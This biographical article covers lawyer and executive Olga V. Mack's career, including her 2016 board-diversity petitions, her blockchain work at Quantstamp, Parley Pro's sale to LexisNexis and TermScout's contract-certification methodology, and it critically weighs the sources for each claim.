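# Olga V. Mack: career as a corporate lawyer, legal-technology executive, teacher and writer

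## Law school, in-house practice and the campaign for women on boards

Olga V. Mack is an American lawyer, technology executive and writer who works on contracts, legal software and the law of artificial intelligence. According to *Olga V. Mack*, her faculty page at UC Law San Francisco, she is chief executive of TermScout, which uses AI to certify contracts as fair, and an adjunct professor at the school. She is also a fellow at CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics.

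Before any of this, Mack was a company lawyer. In 2016, while in that job, she began a campaign to get women onto the boards of large American companies.

### Education and legal posts

Mack earned bachelor's degrees in economics and political science from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2003 and a law degree (J.D.) there in 2006. These dates come from UC Law SF, and there are no firm dates for about the next ten years.

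Mack's decade after law school is documented mostly as a list of employers. VentureBeat's *Olga V. Mack*, an author's note from her later time at the contract-software company Parley Pro, lists the Silicon Valley law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, Yahoo, the payments company Visa, the dating service Zoosk, ClearSlide, and Quantstamp, a blockchain company she moved to after ClearSlide. The note gives no dates, job titles or duties, and it doesn't establish that she worked as a lawyer at every one.

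The evidence is better for Mack's time at ClearSlide, where she was general counsel by 2016. Katia Bloom's profile for *ACC Docket*, part of which appears in VoiceAmerica's *Olga V. Mack*, describes the company as a San Francisco startup that sold sales and marketing software by subscription. Women's eNews' *Olga V. Mack*, a contributor's biography from the same period, also lists her as general counsel.

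In-house counsel are lawyers employed by the company they advise. The general counsel heads the company's legal department, which at a startup can be very small. At a software company, much of the work comes from sales. Large customers want changes to the standard contract, on liability, security or what the vendor may do with their data, and someone has to negotiate those changes before the deal can close. The same person usually also handles privacy law, patents and trademarks, employment disputes and the paperwork for investment rounds. General counsels often attend board meetings and keep the minutes, so they know who the directors are.

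While Mack was at ClearSlide, the Silicon Valley Business Journal and its sister paper, the San Francisco Business Times, named her a Corporate Counsel of the Year. She was one of 16 winners, among them lawyers from Salesforce, Hewlett-Packard and Square, and ClearSlide announced at the time that she was recognized as a "Rising Star". The announcement is undated, but the award was probably made in 2017. The awards dinner was on March 2 and the papers published their profiles on March 3, which in 2017 was a Friday, the day these weeklies appear. After the dinner, ClearSlide said Mack had been honored for her talent for scaling the legal team. The award recurs in her later biographies, and author's notes such as Business Expert Press' *Olga V. Mack* shorten it to "Corporate Counsel of the Year", which implies that there was only one winner.

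ClearSlide reported in another undated notice that the San Francisco Bay Area chapter of the Association of Corporate Counsel, the professional body for in-house lawyers, had also honored several chapter leaders, including Mack. In 2018 the association named her one of its "Top 10 30-Somethings", and ACC Docket's *Olga V. Mack* lists this award first.

Mack also co-founded two organizations for women lawyers. According to Law Insider's *Olga Mack*, SunLaw prepared women in-house lawyers to become general counsels and legal leaders, and WISE helped women law firm partners become rainmakers, the partners who bring in clients.

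### Women Serve on Boards

In 2016 the data firm S&P Global Market Intelligence found no women on the boards of 24 companies in the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's ranking of the largest American companies by revenue. Mack petitioned two of them on Change.org, asking Land O'Lakes, the dairy and farm-supply cooperative, and Discovery Communications, the owner of Discovery Channel and Animal Planet, to add at least one woman each. She called the movement Women Serve on Boards. On its page, *Women Serve On Boards* (2016), she invited others to petition the remaining 22 companies and offered her two petitions as templates.

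They do read like templates. Apart from a description of each company, they are nearly the same text. They make two different kinds of argument.

Mack's first argument was about fairness. In *Request that Land O'Lakes Add at Least One Female Member* (2016), she called it "fundamentally unfair and repugnant" that gender could keep a woman off the board however qualified she was. She added that the next generation needed role models at every level and that change had to start at the top. She made the argument more sharply against Discovery, saying that the company, which sold educational programming and school textbooks, was hypocritical to dedicate itself to advancement while having an all-male board.

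Mack's second argument is about business. Women buy one company's butter and watch the other's channels (Investigation Discovery was the top cable network among women in the last quarter of 2015), so a board without them lacks the perspective of much of its market. She argued that a mixed board would ask different questions and notice new trends sooner. She told both companies that adding women would "significantly increase" their profits, citing a 2015 study by the consulting firm McKinsey and a 2014 study by Catalyst, a research group on women in business.

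The petitions drew few supporters: the Land O'Lakes petition closed with 333, and Mack's *Request: Discovery Communications Add at Least One Female Member* (2016) closed with 328. The movement's page lists a total of 419, well below the sum of the two. If that total counts each person once and is as recent as the other figures, about 240 people signed both. Both petitions are labeled "Victory", but on Change.org the person who started a petition declares victory, so the label is Mack's own judgment and not evidence that either company agreed.

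In a July 2016 essay for Women's eNews, *Collective Silence Won't Help Us Get Into the Boardroom*, Mack attributed the low turnout to people who told her privately that they supported the petitions but would not sign. She estimated that there were at least as many of them as there were signers. She had also received abuse, which she said had at least ended her worry that nobody would care, but the silent supporters bothered her more.

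Mack sorted their reasons for not signing into what she called flavors of fear. Some worked for firms that served Land O'Lakes or Discovery, or might one day, and believed they could not comment in public. One of them wrote that they planned to seek a board seat. A larger group thought signing would breach the unwritten standards of their industry. Others, disproportionately women, feared that employers or clients would retaliate and blacklist them. A few were undergoing background checks for new jobs and wanted to avoid attention until the checks were over. Many offered anonymous donations instead of a signature. When Mack pointed out that Change.org let people sign anonymously, she ended up arguing about whether true anonymity exists on the internet, and about subpoenas and search warrants.

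Mack, who grew up in the Soviet Union, wrote that the threat of economic loss seemed to keep Americans in line as effectively as the Soviet regime had kept its citizens. That is a big comparison to base on messages from her professional network, and she conceded that the sample was unscientific. She also overstated the law when she told readers that every employee has a legal right to engage in political activity. That is roughly true in California, where the labor code stops employers from controlling their workers' politics, but federal law gives workers in private companies no such general right. Some of the people who wouldn't sign may have judged their risk better than she allowed. Still, the essay is useful evidence that the people best placed to press a company about its board, such as its lawyers, bankers and consultants, often depended on it for work.

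### The promise of higher profits

The profit claim is the weakest part of the petitions. As Mack reported it, McKinsey had found that companies in the top quarter for gender diversity were 15% more likely to outperform financially than those in the bottom quarter. McKinsey itself warned that this correlation was not proof of causation. A company that is already doing well may find it easier to recruit women, or feel more pressure to, and size or industry could affect both diversity and returns. McKinsey's measure also covered senior management as well as boards, and adding one woman to an all-male board does not move a company from the bottom quarter to the top. Mack did not address these gaps when she wrote "will significantly increase Discovery Communications' profits".

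Two meta-analyses published in 2015 had already provided better evidence on this question. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies to estimate an overall effect. *Women on Boards and Firm Financial Performance*, by Corinne Post and Kris Byron, combined 140 studies and found that companies with more women directors had slightly better accounting returns, such as return on assets, while the relation with stock-market performance was close to zero. *Does Gender Matter?*, by Jan Luca Pletzer and colleagues, used a stricter set of 20 peer-reviewed studies, covering 3,097 companies, and found an average correlation of 0.01 between the share of women on a board and financial performance. That correlation accounts for about one ten-thousandth of the variation between companies and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

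The two papers rule out a confident promise of large gains from appointing women directors, though neither suggests that women directors harm a company. Investors pressing Discovery in the same months also cited studies that linked diverse boards to better performance, but they did so to ask for a report, while Mack used such studies to forecast profits. Her fairness argument doesn't depend on those studies, because keeping a qualified woman off a board for being a woman is wrong whatever the financial return.

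### What happened at Discovery and Land O'Lakes

Within months, Discovery appointed a woman to its board. It announced in October 2016 that Susan Swain, co-chief executive of the public-affairs broadcaster C-SPAN, would join in December, according to Digital TV Europe's *Discovery appoints C-SPAN co-CEO to the board* (2016). Mack had addressed the petition to people at Discovery including the chairman, Robert Miron, and David Wargo, who led the committee that nominates directors. The timing alone could suggest that the petition worked.

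Trillium Asset Management, an investment firm that picks shares partly on social grounds, had already put a diversity proposal to Discovery before Mack's petition. That proposal, *Discovery Communications* (2015), pointed out that DirecTV, Time Warner and Disney each had more than one woman director. Trillium dated its proposal for the next annual meeting November 18, 2015, several months before the petition, and it became item 3 on the ballot for the shareholders' meeting of May 19, 2016. Trillium, Calvert Investments and Mercy Investment Services led the filing, and the co-filers included the New York State Common Retirement Fund, Connecticut's retirement plans and Philadelphia's pension board, according to Invest with Values' *Information for Discovery Communications Shareholders Regarding Our Board Diversity Proposal* (2016). They wanted a report by September 2016 on what Discovery was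 doing to diversify its board, including whether it considered women and minority candidates in every pool of potential nominees.

Swain's appointment came the month after that deadline. In the announcement, quoted in TVNewsCheck's *Susan Swain To Join Discovery Board*, Miron praised her record of leadership at C-SPAN and her experience in operations and branding. Such praise is standard for new directors and reveals little about why the company looked for a woman in 2016. If outside pressure played a part, it more likely came from the investors, who started earlier, owned stock and had their demand put to a vote of all shareholders. The petition may have contributed, but the sequence of events can be explained without it.

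The Land O'Lakes case is weaker still. Mack addressed that petition to five people at the company, including its chief executive, Chris Policinski, and Change.org still shows all five as "Awaiting response". Policinski could not have done what she asked. Land O'Lakes' *Structure & Governance* explains that farmers and local cooperatives own the company and elect its directors from their own ranks, region by region, for four-year terms, and that the board hires the chief executive. Mack needed to persuade the voting members in each region, and few of the petition's 333 supporters can have been among them. Farm cooperatives were also an unusually hard place to start. Oklahoma State University Extension's *The Need for Board Diversity in Agricultural Cooperatives* cites a 2012 study in which women held about 3% of board seats in agricultural cooperatives, the lowest share of any cooperative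 sector.

The only seats the board could fill itself were for up to three advisers, who served one-year terms without a vote and could come from outside the membership. In 2017 it appointed Joyce Cacho, who had a doctorate in agribusiness and a background in finance and risk management. Land O'Lakes' *Meet your new board members* introduced her alongside three new elected directors, all men. Cacho's appointment may be the victory Mack had in mind, but the petition asked for a director, and Cacho was an adviser without a vote.

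Christine Sukalski, a dairy manager from LeRoy, Minnesota, seems to have been the first woman to win a voting seat on the Land O'Lakes board after the petition, about four years later. The Rhode Island Secretary of State's *Foreign Business Corporation Annual Report* (2020), which Land O'Lakes filed on March 6 of that year, doesn't list her among the directors, but the Kentucky Secretary of State's *Annual Report* (2020), which it filed on June 9, does. By then Beth Ford, a vice president when Mack addressed the petition to her, had become president and chief executive, though neither filing lists her as a director. More women have followed Sukalski, and Land O'Lakes' *Our Board* now includes Sadie Frericks and Gretchen Rockstad among the elected members. It's hard to connect any of this to a web petition in 2016.

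Beyond these two cases, the introduction to *Olga Mack, Impactful Leader, CEO of Parley Pro*, a 2020 interview for Women's History Month, credits Mack with "successfully" persuading more than a dozen Fortune 500 companies to recruit their first woman director. That would be over half of the 24 companies on the 2016 list. The introduction gives no company names, dates or account of the persuasion, and it reads like text that Mack or her employer supplied.

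Many all-male boards appointed women in those years, and many people were urging them to. The Thirty Percent Coalition, whose members include large institutional investors, had been contacting companies since 2012. In its 2020/21 campaign alone it wrote to more than 250, and 65 that had all-male boards then appointed a woman. Even with its members' shareholdings behind it, the coalition can show only that appointments followed its letters. There is less evidence for Mack's dozen. She may have contributed to the appointment at Discovery but is unlikely to have done so at Land O'Lakes, and the other companies are not named.

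### *Get on Board* and California's quota law

After the petitions, Mack turned to helping would-be directors. *Get on Board: Earning Your Ticket to a Corporate Board Seat* (Business Expert Press) was a guide to becoming a director, intended, in the words of its 2020 introduction, to "help demystify board service". This was a sensible next step, because companies that agree to look for a woman still need to find candidates, and most people seeking a first board seat have little idea how boards recruit. By then Mack was also writing a regular column for lawyers on the legal news site Above the Law, which she had begun in 2017.

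The other route was to require companies by law to appoint women. In 2018 California enacted Senate Bill 826, which set a minimum number of women for the boards of public companies based in the state. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Judge Rules That Gender Quotas for Corporate Board Members Violate the California Constitution* (2022), the minimum was one woman on a board of four or fewer directors, two on a board of five, and three on a board of six or more. Mack had asked Discovery for one woman, fewer than the law would have required of a California company with a board of six.

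Mack's part in the bill's passage is poorly documented. According to *Olga Mack, Impactful Leader, CEO of Parley Pro*, she "actively advocated, testified, and mobilized" for it. That would fit the rest of her campaign, and a general counsel who had just run one would have been a natural witness. But the same introduction includes the unsupported figure of a dozen companies, and it doesn't mention a hearing, a committee or a date. It is safest to treat the advocacy as likely and the testimony as her own account.

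Three California taxpayers, backed by the conservative group Judicial Watch, sued the secretary of state over the law. On May 13, 2022, after a trial without a jury, the Los Angeles County Superior Court ruled for them in *Crest v. Padilla* (2022), finding that the quota violated the equal protection clause of the state constitution. Milstead (2022) pointed out in *California Trial Court Strikes Down Women on Boards Law* that the order blocked enforcement of the whole statute, although the ruling did not discuss the law's separate duty to disclose board members to the state.

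California courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that classify people by sex, so the state had to prove a compelling interest and show that the quota was narrowly tailored. It failed to show narrow tailoring, among other things. According to Perkins Coie's *California Court Overturns Board Gender Diversity Statute*, the state had no evidence that legislators had considered gender-neutral alternatives, such as stronger anti-discrimination rules for how boards select directors, and it did not prove that the quota was limited in scope and duration or that it remedied actual discrimination. The secretary of state, Shirley Weber, directed counsel to appeal.

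On July 15, 2022, the superior court entered a final judgment and permanent injunction forbidding the secretary of state to spend any public money on the law. Weber's office is not collecting the data and has removed the four questions about board diversity from the form that public companies file, according to the California Secretary of State's *Women on Boards*.

Investor pressure, which probably did more than the petition at Discovery, has also weakened. Vanguard, one of the largest fund managers, dropped a line from its voting policy that said boards should be diverse in gender, race and ethnicity. Women's share of newly appointed directors fell from 37% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boards Enjoy Increased Investor Support as Markets Deliver and DEI Pressure Fades*. In the 2020 interview, Mack said she wanted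 to see parity on corporate boards in her lifetime.

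## Blockchain and contract software: Quantstamp, Parley Pro and LexisNexis

Mack left legal work for business after ClearSlide. She said on the legal-technology podcast The Geek in Review (*Olga Mack on Valuing Your Skills, Reputation, and Determination*, 2020) that she had been "a very, very happy lawyer" and that the change "just sort of happened".

According to the interview, Mack started at Wilson Sonsini as a litigator because the firm offered her nothing else, and after about three and a half years she wanted to leave. Employers told her that a litigator could not negotiate contracts, so she asked friends for 40 contracts, compared them and wrote an outline. She concluded that every contract has about 20 clauses and that each clause comes in 10 to 20 versions. Visa then hired her for her first in-house job, and at Zoosk she was the second-ranking lawyer.

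Her count fairly describes the standard agreements that companies sign by the hundred, though it is too simple for a merger agreement. Most contract software relies on the same idea, because a program can only sort and compare contracts that resemble each other. Mack worked in blockchain before she moved to contract software.

### Quantstamp and the security of smart contracts

Mack joined Quantstamp, which looks for security flaws in smart contracts, as vice president of strategy. Her job was to find partners for the company and explain the subject to businesses and officials. In Quantstamp's *Meet the Authors*, she said that her work as a privacy and security lawyer had drawn her to the field.

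A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, so that none of them can change it unnoticed. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that carries out agreed steps, such as a payment, when set conditions are met. For example, a buyer might lock money in a smart contract that pays the seller once a carrier confirms delivery, without a bank holding the money in the meantime.

That makes mistakes expensive. As Quantstamp's *Fundamentals of Smart Contract Security Released* explains, smart contracts often control assets directly, nobody can change them once they are on the blockchain, and outsiders can sometimes read the code. (Developers can build in a way to replace the code later, but then users have to trust whoever controls the replacement.)

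The best-known case is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 an attacker took cryptocurrency worth roughly $50 million from it. The fund's program paid out each withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance, so the attacker's program could repeat the same withdrawal many times. Investors recovered their money only because most of Ethereum's users agreed to alter the ledger. A minority refused and kept using the old one. According to Quantstamp, two blockchains rolled back their records after attacks in August 2026. But a rollback can undo legitimate payments made since the theft, and the people who run the network must agree to it.

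An audit is meant to catch such errors before the program goes live. Auditors work out what the program should do, then read the code for ways to make it do something else, such as repeat a withdrawal or let anyone use a command meant only for the owner. They also run tools that search for known kinds of error. For critical parts, they may use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. The developers fix what the auditors report, and the auditors check the fixes.

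A code audit doesn't cover the people and passwords around the code, and much of the money now goes missing through them. Quantstamp counted $6.5 billion in cryptocurrency losses in October 2026, the worst month on record, nearly all of it from the online wallets of one exchange, Binance. Thefts from exchange wallets usually involve stolen keys or deceived staff rather than a faulty smart contract.

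Mack also worked on California's blockchain policy. Her biography for the Women's Media Center describes her as "instrumental" in passing two bills. AB 2658 set up a state working group on blockchain, and SB 838 let some private corporations keep their share records on a blockchain. Quantstamp's interviewer more modestly credited her with having "helped facilitate" the bills. Neither account details what she did, so her influence on the bills is as hard to judge as her part in the law on women directors.

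### Two books on blockchain

Mack co-wrote *Fundamentals of Smart Contract Security* (Momentum Press, 2019), a short technical book, with Ma, Gorzny and two others. They argue that blockchains themselves are secure but the programs that run on them, called smart contracts, often are not. Flaws in smart contracts had by then led to the loss or theft of more than $250 million. The book covers common vulnerabilities and how to write code that avoids them.

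Her co-authors were Richard Ma, Quantstamp's chief executive, and three of its technical staff, Jan Gorzny, Edward Zulkoski and Kacper Bak, all of whom had earned or were completing doctorates at the University of Waterloo, according to The Portobello Bookshop. Mack was the only lawyer among them. She said the aim was to bring the basics of security to a broad audience, including large companies. This was her side of Quantstamp's business, and she probably did not write the chapters on code. The book also served as marketing for Quantstamp, which sold audits, though the risk it described was real.

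Mack wrote the second book, *Blockchain Value*, alone. Business Expert Press published it in December 2020, after she had left the blockchain business. In it, she describes what the technology could add to the handling of data, property and trust, and how very small payments might support new kinds of business. In its summary, the publisher calls blockchain "still largely experimental" but predicts that it "will be transformative in the future". Mack based the book on interviews with chief executives, founders and other executives, according to Stanford Law School's *The Value of Blockchain and Its Impact on Business Models*. Interviews like these are a good way to learn what people are trying to build, but founders have every reason to be hopeful, so their answers are poor evidence of whether it will work.

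Mack herself was less enthusiastic about blockchain when she talked to lawyers. In an interview with Donegan in *Exploring new technologies*, she named contract management as the biggest innovation in legal technology. She said blockchain and AI were technologies, not solutions. She compared blockchain to electricity, which is useless without something to power, and thought lawyers shouldn't need to know it was there. By then she was running a company that sold ordinary cloud software for contracts written in English.

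### How Mack came to run Parley Pro

That company was Parley Pro, of Los Altos, California. Lilian Caldeira, a management consultant, and Roman Kisin, an engineering executive, founded it in 2015 because they were tired of slow contract negotiations, according to Feedough's *Parley Pro Startup Review*. Caldeira was still chief executive in May 2019, when Parley Pro announced two other appointments. Mack was still at Quantstamp that summer, according to Metacast's *Securing Smart Contracts* (2019), a podcast listing dated August 1 that gives her title there.

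On September 23, 2019, Parley Pro (2019) announced that its board had made Mack president, chief executive and chair. Caldeira became chief product officer and kept a seat on the board. Mack told The Geek in Review that the company had approached her, which she attributed partly to her experience with new technology and her interest in the future of in-house work. She was also well placed to sell the product, because most of its users were in-house lawyers, and she had been one for years and wrote columns that they read.

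Shulman Rogers' *LexisNexis Acquires Parley Pro* (2022), a press release from the law firm that represented Parley Pro in the sale, contradicts this history by calling Mack "Co-Founder and CEO". This is almost certainly a mistake. The company's own 2019 announcement identifies Caldeira as a co-founder and Mack as a newcomer, and Mack's later biography for the Corporate Counsel & Compliance Exchange calls her the "lateral CEO", "lateral" being lawyers' term for someone hired from another employer. Shulman Rogers had worked with Parley Pro for a little over two years, so it may have known the company only with Mack in charge.

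Parley Pro's product was already on the market when Mack joined, though the same biography credits her with having "successfully taken to market" the product. UC Today's *ParleyPro Review* (2019) appeared a week before her appointment, and Caldeira said at the handover that the company had grown by more than 300% in the past year. Caldeira gave no starting figure, so the percentage doesn't show how large the company had become. There are no public revenue or customer figures for Mack's years either, so the "significant growth" in her biography can't be checked.

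Parley Pro was small for its field. It raised $6.3 million over four rounds, according to Crunchbase figures in Global Legal Post's *LexisNexis acquires Parley Pro to bolster its CounselLink enterprise legal management platform*. SirionLabs, another contract-software company, announced an $85 million round on the day news of Parley Pro's sale came out.

### A sales contract from request to renewal

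Parley Pro sold contract lifecycle management (CLM) software, which handles a contract from first request to renewal. For example, when a software company wants to sell a hospital a one-year subscription, the salesperson fills in a request and the system drafts the contract from a template the company's lawyers have approved. If the deal includes an unusual discount, the system can send the draft to the finance department before the customer sees it.

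Then the hospital's lawyers ask for changes. Traditionally, the two sides email a Word file back and forth with the changes marked, which lawyers call redlining. The hospital edits the liability clause and returns the file, but the seller's security team has meanwhile commented on an older copy, so somebody has to combine the two versions before sending a third. Months later, it can be hard to tell who proposed a sentence or why the other side accepted it.

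With Parley Pro, the seller invited the hospital into a single online document, where lawyers could argue about liability in one clause while the security teams settled another. The system recorded each change and who made it. Mack promised to "help bring contracting out of the dark ages" when she was appointed.

After the two sides agree, the system sends the contract to an electronic-signature service such as DocuSign and stores the signed copy where staff can search for it. It also tracks dates and sends reminders. If the subscription renews automatically unless someone cancels 60 days before it ends, a reminder gives the hospital's account manager time to call, or the seller's lawyers time to fix a bad clause.

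Parley Pro's main selling point was online negotiation, which only works if the other side agrees to use it. A hospital's lawyers may deal with dozens of vendors and not want to learn each one's system. LexisNexis, the product's later owner, lets such lawyers keep using Word. Above the Law's *LexisNexis CounselLink Reimagines the Redline* (2025) describes how the current version still accepts redlined Word files, and LexisNexis' *What is CounselLink+ Contract Lifecycle Management (CLM)?* advertises an add-in for editing contracts without leaving Word.

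Parley Pro always cited 40% as the time its software saved, first as a minimum and later as a maximum. In 2019 the company said that the software cut review and negotiation times "by at least 40 percent". Mack told Donegan that it shortened negotiation by "40% or more". By the sale in 2022 the claim had become "up to 40%", and it applied to contracting time as a whole.

None of these statements came with a study, the number of contracts examined or a description of what the company had measured, and no independent test seems to have been published. The nearest thing to evidence is the seven customer stories listed in *CounselLink B2B Case Studies & Customer Successes*. According to one headline, the Center for Sustainable Energy negotiated contracts 50% faster, but companies choose their happiest customers for such stories. The software could plausibly save some time, since combining versions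 by hand is slow, but much of a negotiation is spent waiting for people to decide, and software does less to shorten that wait.

### The sale to LexisNexis

The legal-information company LexisNexis (2022) announced on May 9, 2022 that it had bought Parley Pro. The parties did not disclose the price, according to MergerLinks' *RELX-backed LexisNexis completed the acquisition of Parley Pro*, so the investors' return on their $6.3 million is unknown.

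LexisNexis already sold CounselLink, a system for running a company's legal department. Its two main parts were legal-spend tools, which check and analyze bills from outside law firms, and matter-management tools, which keep track of lawsuits, deals and other legal work. Sean Fitzpatrick, who ran LexisNexis in North America and the UK, called contract management the "critical third pillar". In-house lawyers spend much of their time on contracts, and CounselLink's customers had to do that work in another program. Some of CounselLink's competitors already offered contract tools, and buying Parley Pro was presumably quicker for LexisNexis than building its own tools.

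Mack joined LexisNexis as vice president and chief executive of Parley Pro, according to LawNext's *LexisNexis Acquires CLM Company Parley Pro as Part of Broader Enhancement* (2022). LexisNexis introduced the combined product, CounselLink CLM, on March 1, 2023, according to its *CounselLink Introduces Contract Lifecycle Management and Enhanced Work Intake Features* (2023). Aaron Pierce, CounselLink's head of product management, said that competitors' contract tools tended to have "more of a bolt-on feel". But the first version of CounselLink CLM was also only loosely integrated. Legal Tech Monitor's *Building on Its Acquisition of Parley Pro, LexisNexis Adds Contract Lifecycle Management* (2023) reports that it added a "Contracts" tab to CounselLink that opened Parley Pro, and that customers needed subscriptions to both. LexisNexis later merged the contract tools fully into the main system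 and renamed it CounselLink+.

Mack oversaw the integration, according to Legaltech News' *Contract Startup TermScout Announces Olga V. Mack as New CEO* (2025). There is little else on her work at LexisNexis, and Pierce and Fitzpatrick spoke for the company at the 2023 launch. Sources also differ on her title. LawNext's *Olga Mack Named CEO of TermScout to Lead Its Development* (2025) calls her chief executive of CounselLink, which would mean the whole system, while her 2023 speaker's page at ChIPs Network, an organization for women in technology law, gives "VP & CEO of CounselLink CLM". The narrower title fits better with her background at Parley Pro.

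Some customers thought the product got worse under its new owner. Two reviewed it in March 2024 on SoftwareReviews' page *What is CounselLink CLM?* One, who had chosen Parley Pro in 2019 for its notifications, complained that these had since failed twice for long periods and that customer service had collapsed. The other wrote that the company had become bureaucratic and unresponsive, but still recommended the software. These are only two reviews, and the site's overall scores were good, with 92 out of 100 for plans to renew. Still, missed notifications are a serious fault because people buy the product partly to avoid missing renewal dates.

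Mack left LexisNexis in 2024 and became chief executive of TermScout the following April.

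## TermScout and the certification of contracts, 2025 and 2026

TermScout was about seven years old when Mack took over. Otto Hanson had started it in Denver to help companies understand the contracts that software vendors ask them to sign. The vendors write these contracts, which are long, and buyers normally have to pay a lawyer to find out whether the terms are reasonable.

TermScout launched publicly in February 2021 with ratings of the standard contracts of about 150 vendors, including Salesforce, Google and Microsoft. Anyone could look up a contract's overall rating for free. Readers who wanted the details could buy a single report or subscribe for $199 a month per user, according to LawSites' *TermScout Launches with Customer Favorability Ratings on 150 Top Software Vendors' Contracts* (2021).

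TermScout was already certifying contracts as well. Under its early *Certification Standards*, which carry a 2020 copyright, a contract had to meet some minimum terms and score at least 6 out of 10. The company called scoring "inherently subjective" and advised against basing large purchases on it.

In May 2022 TermScout announced that it had raised $5 million from investors led by NFX and Ground Up Ventures, according to LawSites' *With the Mission of Turning Contracts into Data, TermScout Raises $5M* (2022). It was already selling certification under the name Certify, as a "seal of approval" that vendors could show to buyers.

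Hanson's next product was Screens, an online marketplace that opened in January 2024. Lawyers could write a set of tests for a certain kind of contract, and AI would apply them to any contract a user uploaded. The American Arbitration Association offered a set for dispute-resolution clauses. Some sets were free and others cost up to $24.99, with TermScout taking a share of sales. Hanson told Ambrogi (*TermScout Launches Screens, First of Its Kind Marketplace for Lawyers*, 2024) that because of GPT-4, the company had come to see such a marketplace as the best way to help people understand contracts.

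A year later Agiloft, which sells contract lifecycle management software, bought Screens but not TermScout. Six employees went to Agiloft, including Hanson and the chief technology officer, Evan Harris. Three of the six were engineers, according to Legal IT Insider's *Agiloft acquires Screens for GenAI contract review and standardisation*.

### What was left for Mack

TermScout kept Certify, its data on market terms and several long-serving employees. Hanson stayed on the board and said that the company was in late-stage talks with "a few proven CEOs", according to Artificial Lawyer's *CLM Agiloft Buys Screens, TermScout Will Continue* (2025). Mack, who had already run and sold Parley Pro, became CEO in April.

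Mack took over a company that had just lost its founder, its technical head and its newest product. When she was appointed, LawSites reported that TermScout's customers were now vendors, who paid to have their own contracts certified. Mack had not invented contract certification, and her job was mostly to sell it, by persuading vendors to pay for a badge and buyers to care about it. The company called certified contracts a new product category, and Mack promised "contracts that close themselves".

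### How a contract earns the badge

TermScout now calls its analysis Certify and its public badge TrustMark. A vendor submits its standard contract and any related policies or exhibits. TermScout then uses Certify to answer a fixed list of questions about the text, such as whether the vendor must tell the customer about a data breach and how much notice the customer must give to stop an automatic renewal. An algorithm scores the answers by which side they favor, and human reviewers check the results. Mack said in 2025 that the system looked at "almost 1,000 points", while TermScout's 2026 reports give a figure of just over 750.

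A contract must then pass the three tests in TermScout's *Contract Review and Certification Methodology*. The first is favorability. A contract passes if TermScout rates it balanced, meaning each side gets at least 40% of what TermScout scores, or customer-favorable, meaning the customer gets more than 60%. It fails if the vendor gets more than 60%.

The contract also needs a clarity rating of medium or high. TermScout probably added this test recently, because its older product page, *Certify™*, lists only the other two.

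Finally, the contract must not contain any "Deal Breakers", terms so risky that a single one is enough to fail it. The list varies with the type of contract. For software and services, it includes a vendor's refusal to accept any liability, a missing promise of confidentiality, and a clause that gives the customer's intellectual property to the vendor. It also includes terms that stop the customer from competing with the vendor, recruiting its staff or buying similar services elsewhere.

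TermScout is inconsistent about whether a contract must also match the market. *How does TrustMark work?*, a TermScout help page, says the badge verifies that an agreement is "market-aligned". Under the methodology, market data informs the scoring and gives buyers context, but a contract need not match the market. If most vendors in a field write one-sided contracts, a typical contract will fail and a balanced one will be unusual. The methodology is more detailed and fits the scoring better, so the badge is best read as a judgment about balance.

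### Cobalt's score of 80%

Cobalt, a company that tests its customers' computer systems by trying to break into them, went through this process in early 2026 and announced the results in March. It said its standard terms had scored 80% for customer favorability, which put it in the top 7% of all vendors TermScout had compared. Cobalt also chose to have its terms compared with those of defined competitors, and advertised that it ranked in the top two.

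The public report behind the badge, TermScout's *Cobalt Platform Services Agreement Review & Rating*, now puts Cobalt in the top 8%, perhaps because TermScout has added contracts to the comparison since the announcement. Among the seven competitors listed, Synack and Rapid7 come closest, with terms rated 60% in the customer's favor. Three others favor the vendor, including Astra, whose terms are rated 90% in the vendor's favor.

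TermScout also scored Cobalt's contract by topic:

| Topic | Score in the customer's favor |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 90% |
| Liability and risk | 70% |
| Term and termination | 70% |
| Restrictions | 70% |
| Payment | 60% |
| Intellectual property | 60% |

These six scores average 70%, so TermScout must have calculated the 80% total another way, probably by giving some terms more weight. The public report doesn't show any weights, so a buyer can't recalculate the total.

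The individual findings are probably more useful to a buyer than the total. Cobalt has to notify customers of a security breach that affects their data, and it can't end the contract without cause. But it makes no commitment about uptime, the share of time its service will be available. If another company buys Cobalt, Cobalt can transfer the contract without the customer's consent, but a customer that is bought needs Cobalt's consent to do the same. A buyer who depends on the service every day might care more about the missing uptime commitment than about the 80%.

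The score also covers only what is in the contract. TermScout does not test a vendor's security or check that the vendor keeps its promises. It ignores order forms and negotiated changes unless they were part of the review, and in Cobalt's case it assumed an ordinary paying, non-government customer based in the United States.

The badge applies only to the version of the contract that TermScout reviewed, but the company acknowledges in its methodology that the TrustMark page does not currently show buyers the version details or review date. A vendor could change its terms after certification, and a buyer would have no easy way to notice. TermScout could fix this by showing the review date on the page.

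### The seller pays

Vendors pay TermScout to certify their contracts, and the certification is meant to reassure the vendors' customers. This gives TermScout a reason to be lenient, because a certifier that fails too many clients will struggle to find new ones. Credit-rating agencies have the same problem, because bond issuers pay for the ratings that investors rely on. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

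*The New Trust Signal*, a TermScout post promoting certification, similarly argues that buyers can't put much weight on a vendor's description of its own contract as fair, because even an honest vendor has a conflict of interest. That reasoning also applies, though less strongly, to a reviewer the vendor has hired.

Vendors don't always make the arrangement clear. Transcend, a privacy-software company whose contract TermScout certified in 2026, disclosed in a note to its announcement that it had engaged TermScout for the review. Cobalt called its certification independent and did not mention paying for it.

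TermScout replies that vendors cannot pay for a better result, edit the findings or choose how their contract is presented. It applies the same questions and scoring to every contract of a given type, and the pass marks are public. The company says that most contracts fail the first time, but gives no figure. A vendor that fails can remove the offending terms and try again. Removing those terms gives its customers a better contract, which may be the most useful effect of certification.

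The best evidence for TermScout's reply is the detail in its public reports. A buyer can check each finding about Cobalt, including the unflattering ones, against Cobalt's contract, whereas investors before 2008 could rarely examine the mortgages behind a security. TermScout also has buyers among its customers. Legaltech Hub's *TermScout Certify* describes Certify as a tool for procurement, legal and finance teams that evaluate vendors' contracts, and inflated scores would be of little use to them.

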